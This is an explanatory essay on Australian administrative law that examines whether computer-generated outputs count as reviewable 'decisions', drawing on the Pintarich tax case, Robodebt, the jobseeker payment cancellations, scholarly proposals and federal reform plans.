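Something close to this has happened. In *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*, Huggins (2025) describes an August 2025 Commonwealth Ombudsman report on the employment department's system for enforcing jobseekers' obligations. The department had unlawfully ended 964 people's payments. Since 2022 the law had required someone to exercise a discretion before cancelling a payment, but the department had not made sure that its system complied. Social security law already had a deeming provision, which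 could establish whose decisions these were but could not meet the requirement that someone exercise a discretion.

### The proposed amendment

In 2020, Ng and colleagues proposed that Parliament amend the definition of "decision" in the ADJR Act to include "a decision wholly or partly made by an automated system", and make a similar change to the statute for the tribunal that then handled merits review. The alternative was to provide for court review in each statute that gives an agency its powers. Ng set out the same choice in 2021 and again preferred to amend the ADJR Act, because this "one-step solution" meant Parliament would not have to work through every other statute. She added that without reform the ADJR Act could become even less important as a route to court.

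The practical case for this is strong. There are so many statutes that Parliament would probably miss some, and people affected by those would still face the present uncertainty. The amendment would also remove the government's best argument for the broad reading of *Pintarich* in ordinary ADJR Act cases.

However, the proposed wording defines a decision as including certain decisions, so a government lawyer could still argue that a computer's output was never a decision. Referring instead to an "outcome" or "output" that an automated system produces would avoid this problem.

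Even a well-drafted amendment to the ADJR Act would settle only what people can challenge under that Act, not whether an official had exercised a power under another one. It would not have helped Pintarich, who could already challenge the 2016 decision and needed to show that someone had used the power in section 8AAG in December 2014. Amending the individual statutes is slower, but a deeming provision in each can settle whether a power has been exercised. Parliament also cannot change the meaning of "officer" in section 75(v) of the Constitution by amending an ordinary Act. Amending the ADJR Act alone would therefore deal with Ng and O'Sullivan's main worry but would not solve the problem in *Pintarich*.

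Ng now puts less weight on litigation. In *Combatting the Code book forum*, a reply to reviewers of her book on automated government, Ng (2025) still calls for legal reform but says that it "alone will not suffice". By the time a case reaches court, she writes, "it is almost too late", because the harm has already been done. She wants agencies to assess risks before they use a system and audit it afterwards, with external oversight from parliamentary committees and ombudsmen. She also wants a compulsory public register of the AI tools that government uses. The case of the 964 jobseekers supports her emphasis on prevention. A wider definition of "decision" might have made it easier for them to sue after their payments stopped, but checking the software when the law changed in 2022 could have kept the payments going.

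## How have courts, scholars and government responded?

The High Court declined to hear Pintarich's case, so it did not settle the disagreement between the majority and Kerr. An appeal to that court requires its permission, called special leave. The High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed for Determination* (2018) shows that on 17 October 2018 the court dismissed Pintarich's application with costs, along with the other 24 applications on the list. Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018), a law firm's note on the outcome, reports that the court refused leave because the appeal had "insufficient prospects of success".

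The refusal of special leave left the two-to-one ruling in place but did not add to its authority, because such a refusal sets no precedent. The brief reason given also does not show what the justices thought of the mental-process requirement. They may have agreed with the majority or thought Pintarich would lose on these facts whichever test applied. Huggins, commenting on the case the following month, called the refusal a "missed opportunity" to reconsider what counts as a decision now that agencies rely so much on automated processes.

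### The tax office's response

Soon after the refusal, Commissioner Chris Jordan and other senior tax officials faced questions about the letter at Senate Estimates, where Australian senators examine government spending and administration. Huggins recounts that Senator Eric Abetz asked how the tax office would assure taxpayers they could rely on its correspondence. Abetz said that when the office makes mistakes it should "own up to them and not make the taxpayer suffer". Second Commissioner Neil Olesen agreed that sending the letter in error looked bad, and said the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

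Olesen's answer dealt with future letters, not with the interest Pintarich still owed. Woellner (2020) took the title *‘It is a bad look’* from the official's phrase but applied it to the refusal to waive that interest. Woellner accepts that the tax office's position "may have been technically correct" but finds it harsh, because the office caused the problem and both Pintarich and the bank acted on the letter. This criticism does not depend on the meaning of "decision". The office had a broad enough power to remit interest that it could win its legal argument about 2014 and still honour the letter. The Deputy Commissioner waived part of the interest in 2016. Lian's *A bad look ATO speaks up on Federal Court ruling* omits this and reports that Pintarich was liable for the "entire amount". The partial waiver weakens Woellner's criticism but does not explain why Pintarich had to pay the rest.

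Woellner also says Celantano could not have proofread the final letter, because the tax office's system did not allow it. If so, the office would have had to change the system to prevent the mistake, since telling officers to be more careful would not have worked.

Tax practitioners disagreed about how much the legal point mattered. The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, published a comment that called the question of whether there was a decision "intellectually engaging" but "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, thought the point might be quite helpful to the tax office, which could argue in other disputes that one of its letters had no decision behind it. Campbell called the letter in the case a "Clayton's decision", Australian slang for something that only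 looks like the real thing.

### Later judgments

Huggins thinks the majority set a broader precedent, and she cited *Grass v Slattery* (2018), a Federal Court judgment by Justice Bromwich, as an example. The NSW Bar Association's *New judgments* lists the case under misfeasance in public office, a claim for damages against an official who has deliberately abused a power, and mentions a question about whether the officials acted with malice. A court hearing such a claim has to consider what the officials were thinking, whether or not they used a computer. The case therefore supports Huggins's view that judges may apply the majority's general statement in other fields, but it is weak evidence that they will use it to keep automated decisions out of court.

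In *Zhang v Commissioner of Taxation* (2025), the Federal Court of Australia considered an entry on a tax office account. The office had recorded about $1.8 million of Li Zhang's income tax debt as uneconomical to pursue. In August 2022 an officer put the debt back on the account, an accounting step the office calls a "re-raise", and in 2024 the office took $391,735.78 from his bank deposit. Zhang asked for judicial review under the ADJR Act, and one issue was whether the re-raise was reviewable. According to an internal email, the purpose of the re-raise was "clarity of accounting only".

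Justice Younan dismissed the application. The judge did not cite *Pintarich*, which would have been of little use because an officer had made the entry on purpose and left a note saying so. The problem was the entry's legal effect. The judge set out the High Court's test from *Griffith University v Tang* (2005) for whether a decision is "made under an enactment", the third of the ADJR Act's requirements. The enactment must expressly or impliedly require or authorise the decision, and the decision must itself confer, alter or otherwise affect legal rights or obligations.

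Neither part of the *Tang* test mentions a mental process. When software refuses someone a payment, the refusal might well satisfy the second part, since it affects what the person can claim. The first part is harder to satisfy, because if a statute gives the Secretary of a department the power to refuse, a government lawyer could say that it does not authorise software to do so. The lawyer could then raise the objection from *Pintarich* again under another of the Act's requirements, even if a court accepted that the output was a "decision".

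In their discussions of what counts as a decision, neither Huggins in 2021 nor the welfare law scholar Terry Carney in 2026 cites a judgment in which a court refused to review a fully automated decision because of *Pintarich*. The risk may still be real, because many people with a small automated debt will never sue, and a lawyer may advise against suing for fear of a preliminary dispute over the word "decision". But eight years after *Pintarich*, the worry still rests mainly on what government lawyers could argue.

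### Robodebt and the missing decisions

Robodebt was a much larger test of whether people could challenge automated decisions. According to Huggins, the scheme initially produced 20,000 notices of income discrepancies a week, as many as the department had previously produced manually in a year. In November 2019, Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders in *Amato v Commonwealth* with the Commonwealth's consent. Ng describes the orders as declaring the automated decisions irrational and therefore unlawful.

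Huggins explains that the fault was in the evidence, because a debt presumed from averaged tax data did not rest on "probative material", meaning material that could prove the person owed the money. Averaging assumes that someone earned the same amount every fortnight, but the Social Security Act bases entitlement on what the person earned in each fortnight.

Huggins mentions no argument in *Amato* about the meaning of "decision". The Commonwealth consented to the orders, so the judge did not have to choose between competing arguments on any point. The Commonwealth would probably have struggled to deny that there was a decision, since section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act authorised computers to make them. *Amato* shows that a person could still win a case about an automated debt eighteen months after the appeal ruling in *Pintarich*, but not what a court would do if the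 government argued that there was no decision.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, describes another way the requirement for a "decision" kept people from getting a debt reviewed. Someone who disputed a debt could seek merits review at the tribunal only after the department had made a final decision. Carney says the department deliberately refused to make one, or put it off when people pressed for it. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and about one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal.

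This gives some support to Ng and O'Sullivan's concern that agencies can use the word "decision" to avoid scrutiny. But the department took advantage of the rule from *Bond* that a decision must generally be final, not the mental-process requirement, and it could have withheld final decisions just as easily if staff had calculated every debt by hand. Carney also blames the tiring rounds of internal review and the government's conduct when it lost. The tribunal ruled against Robodebt about 210 times at its first level, where hearings and reasons were private. The government never appealed, so none of those cases reached the second level, where the reasons would have become public.

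### Scholars on who has to do the thinking

The legal commentary on *Pintarich* is mostly critical, and Woellner is a rare exception in conceding that the tax office may have been technically right. Much of the commentary discusses the case rather than Ng and O'Sullivan's article. Huggins's 2018 comment predates the article, but in her 2021 article she quotes Ng and O'Sullivan's criticism of the majority and relies on them for the difficulty with section 75(v). Carney cites their article on the scope of "decision" and on the restriction that comes from *Bond*.

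In 2018 Huggins discussed the presumption of regularity. When an official appears to exercise a power, the law presumes that the official has met the conditions for doing so. Pintarich argued that the tax office undermined this presumption by pursuing him for interest that its own letter had apparently waived. Evidence such as Celantano's notes can rebut the presumption, but the argument explains why people who receive official letters do not expect to have to investigate how the agency wrote them.

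In 2021 Huggins added a point missing from Ng and O'Sullivan's criticism. The majority expected a human to have thought about the interest, but no rule required anyone to check the system's output. An agency can therefore send out unread letters and later rely on nobody having considered their contents. Huggins thinks the majority implied that section 8AAG was unsuitable for full automation, because its conditions call for judgement.

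A duty to check would not be enough by itself. If an officer ignored it, they would still have reached no conclusion, so there would be no decision under the majority's test. The law would also have to stop an agency from benefiting from its own failure to check.

Huggins prefers Kerr's approach, but she wants legislation as well as new case law because she does not think judges can solve the problem alone. Federal courts can rule only where someone's rights, duties or liabilities are at stake, so an agency that is unsure whether it has translated a statute correctly into code cannot ask a judge before using the software. By the time an affected person sues, the software may have made the same mistake thousands of times.

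She also draws on Will Bateman's *Algorithmic Decision-making and Legality* (2020). Bateman asked whether officials who rely on an automated system without an "active intellectual process" have failed to consider what the law requires them to consider. He also pointed out that where a statute requires reasons, they must come from the person who actually exercised the power, so it is doubtful that software could supply them. If a court accepts that there is a decision, the absence of human thought can be a reason to set it aside, whereas on the majority's approach it means that no decision exists.

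The legal scholar David Tan calls the general issue the "Thought Problem": whether administrative law should treat algorithms as thinking. In an article for the *Adelaide Law Review*, Tan proposed three principles for dealing with it:

- **Manifestation:** an algorithm's output can be a decision if the outside world would understand the agency's conduct as the product of a thinking person.
- **Implementation:** the officials who put the algorithm into use are responsible for it.
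- **Equivalent treatment:** the law should treat an algorithm in the same way as a human who reasoned similarly.

Tan does not claim to have settled which is best, but suggests that equivalent treatment is the most complete.

The manifestation principle is close to Kerr's test. It would probably make the tax office's letter a decision, since Pintarich and his bank both understood it as one. The implementation principle would make someone at the tax office answerable for the template, but being answerable for a standard sentence may not amount to deciding to waive $318,000.

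To apply equivalent treatment, a court would have to imagine a clerk putting figures into standard paragraphs, as the template did. That clerk would not have considered whether to waive the interest, so there might be no decision about it. But a clerk who compared a claimant's income with a legal limit and refused the claim would have made a decision, and so would software that did the same. A court could therefore accept the result in *Pintarich* and still allow people to challenge fully automated refusals. The comparison is harder with machine learning because, as Huggins notes, even the programmers may be unable to explain how such a system reached its result.

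### Plans for a federal framework

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Commonwealth consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected by automated decisions would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works. Independent experts would be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The recommendation, as Carney quotes it, refers to "those affected by decisions" but does not define "decision".

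The Attorney-General's Department discussed the definition of "decision" in a consultation paper in November 2024. Carney credits the department with recognising that *Bond* restricts access to review and that the definition needs reconsidering. Officials spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 submissions. The government then took no further action on it until July 2026, when it committed to developing a framework, led by the Attorney-General, for automated decision-making in federal agencies. Carney, writing after that announcement, says that broadening the definition "remains a work in progress".

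One difficulty is deciding how broad the definition should be, since an automated process can involve many small steps, most of them harmless. Carney would include the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a statistical tool that assigns unemployed people to levels of employment support. The assignment affects their ability to meet the conditions for payment, but at present it is not final enough for merits review. Carney would not give individuals a right to merits review when software selects cases for fraud investigation, because a human investigator also has to choose which cases to look at first. The amendment that Ng and colleagues proposed would not settle either example, because both tools operate at an early stage and the obstacle is the requirement that a decision be final.

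Parliament has changed related law but has not answered these questions. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 created a tribunal for merits review, whose president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that emerge from its cases. People still need a "decision" before they can apply to the tribunal.

From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" them. Under this wording, a program can make a decision, and the requirement also covers preparatory steps that would usually fail the *Bond* test. But organisations need only disclose that they use such a program, not how it works, and the amendment does not give anyone a right to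 judicial review. Neither Act settles whether an automated output is a "decision" under the ADJR Act.

After the unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments, the employment department promised in December 2025 that public servants would again always be "involved" in decisions to penalise people for not meeting their obligations. This would partly provide the check that Huggins found missing. However, "involved" is vague enough to cover what Celantano did in producing Pintarich's letter.

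### Combatting the Code

Ng's 2025 book *Combatting the Code* covers a wider range of legal challenges. According to a summary on AUSPUBLAW, an Australian public law blog, it compares judicial review for rationality, anti-discrimination law, privacy and data protection, and freedom of information in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Someone who sues for discrimination or requests documents does not have to prove that a computer's output was a "decision" under the ADJR Act, so these areas offer some ways to avoid that problem. But a discrimination claim requires unequal treatment of a kind the law prohibits, and obtaining documents does not restore a payment.

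The AUSPUBLAW summary calls the comparison "an impressive feat" and emphasises Ng's proposal for internal managerial controls alongside legal and political ones. Carney also thinks the book is important, but doubts managerial measures in general and says that relying on them requires "heroic optimism" about the bureaucracy's ability to correct itself. The unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments after Robodebt support this scepticism.

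Ng also wants external oversight, but Robodebt is a reason for caution there too. The Royal Commission found that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had left doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Robodebt ran for more than three years before a court case ended it, which supports Ng's complaint that litigation comes too late. But according to Carney, the tribunal, the Ombudsman, parliamentary committees and a public campaign had all failed to stop it.
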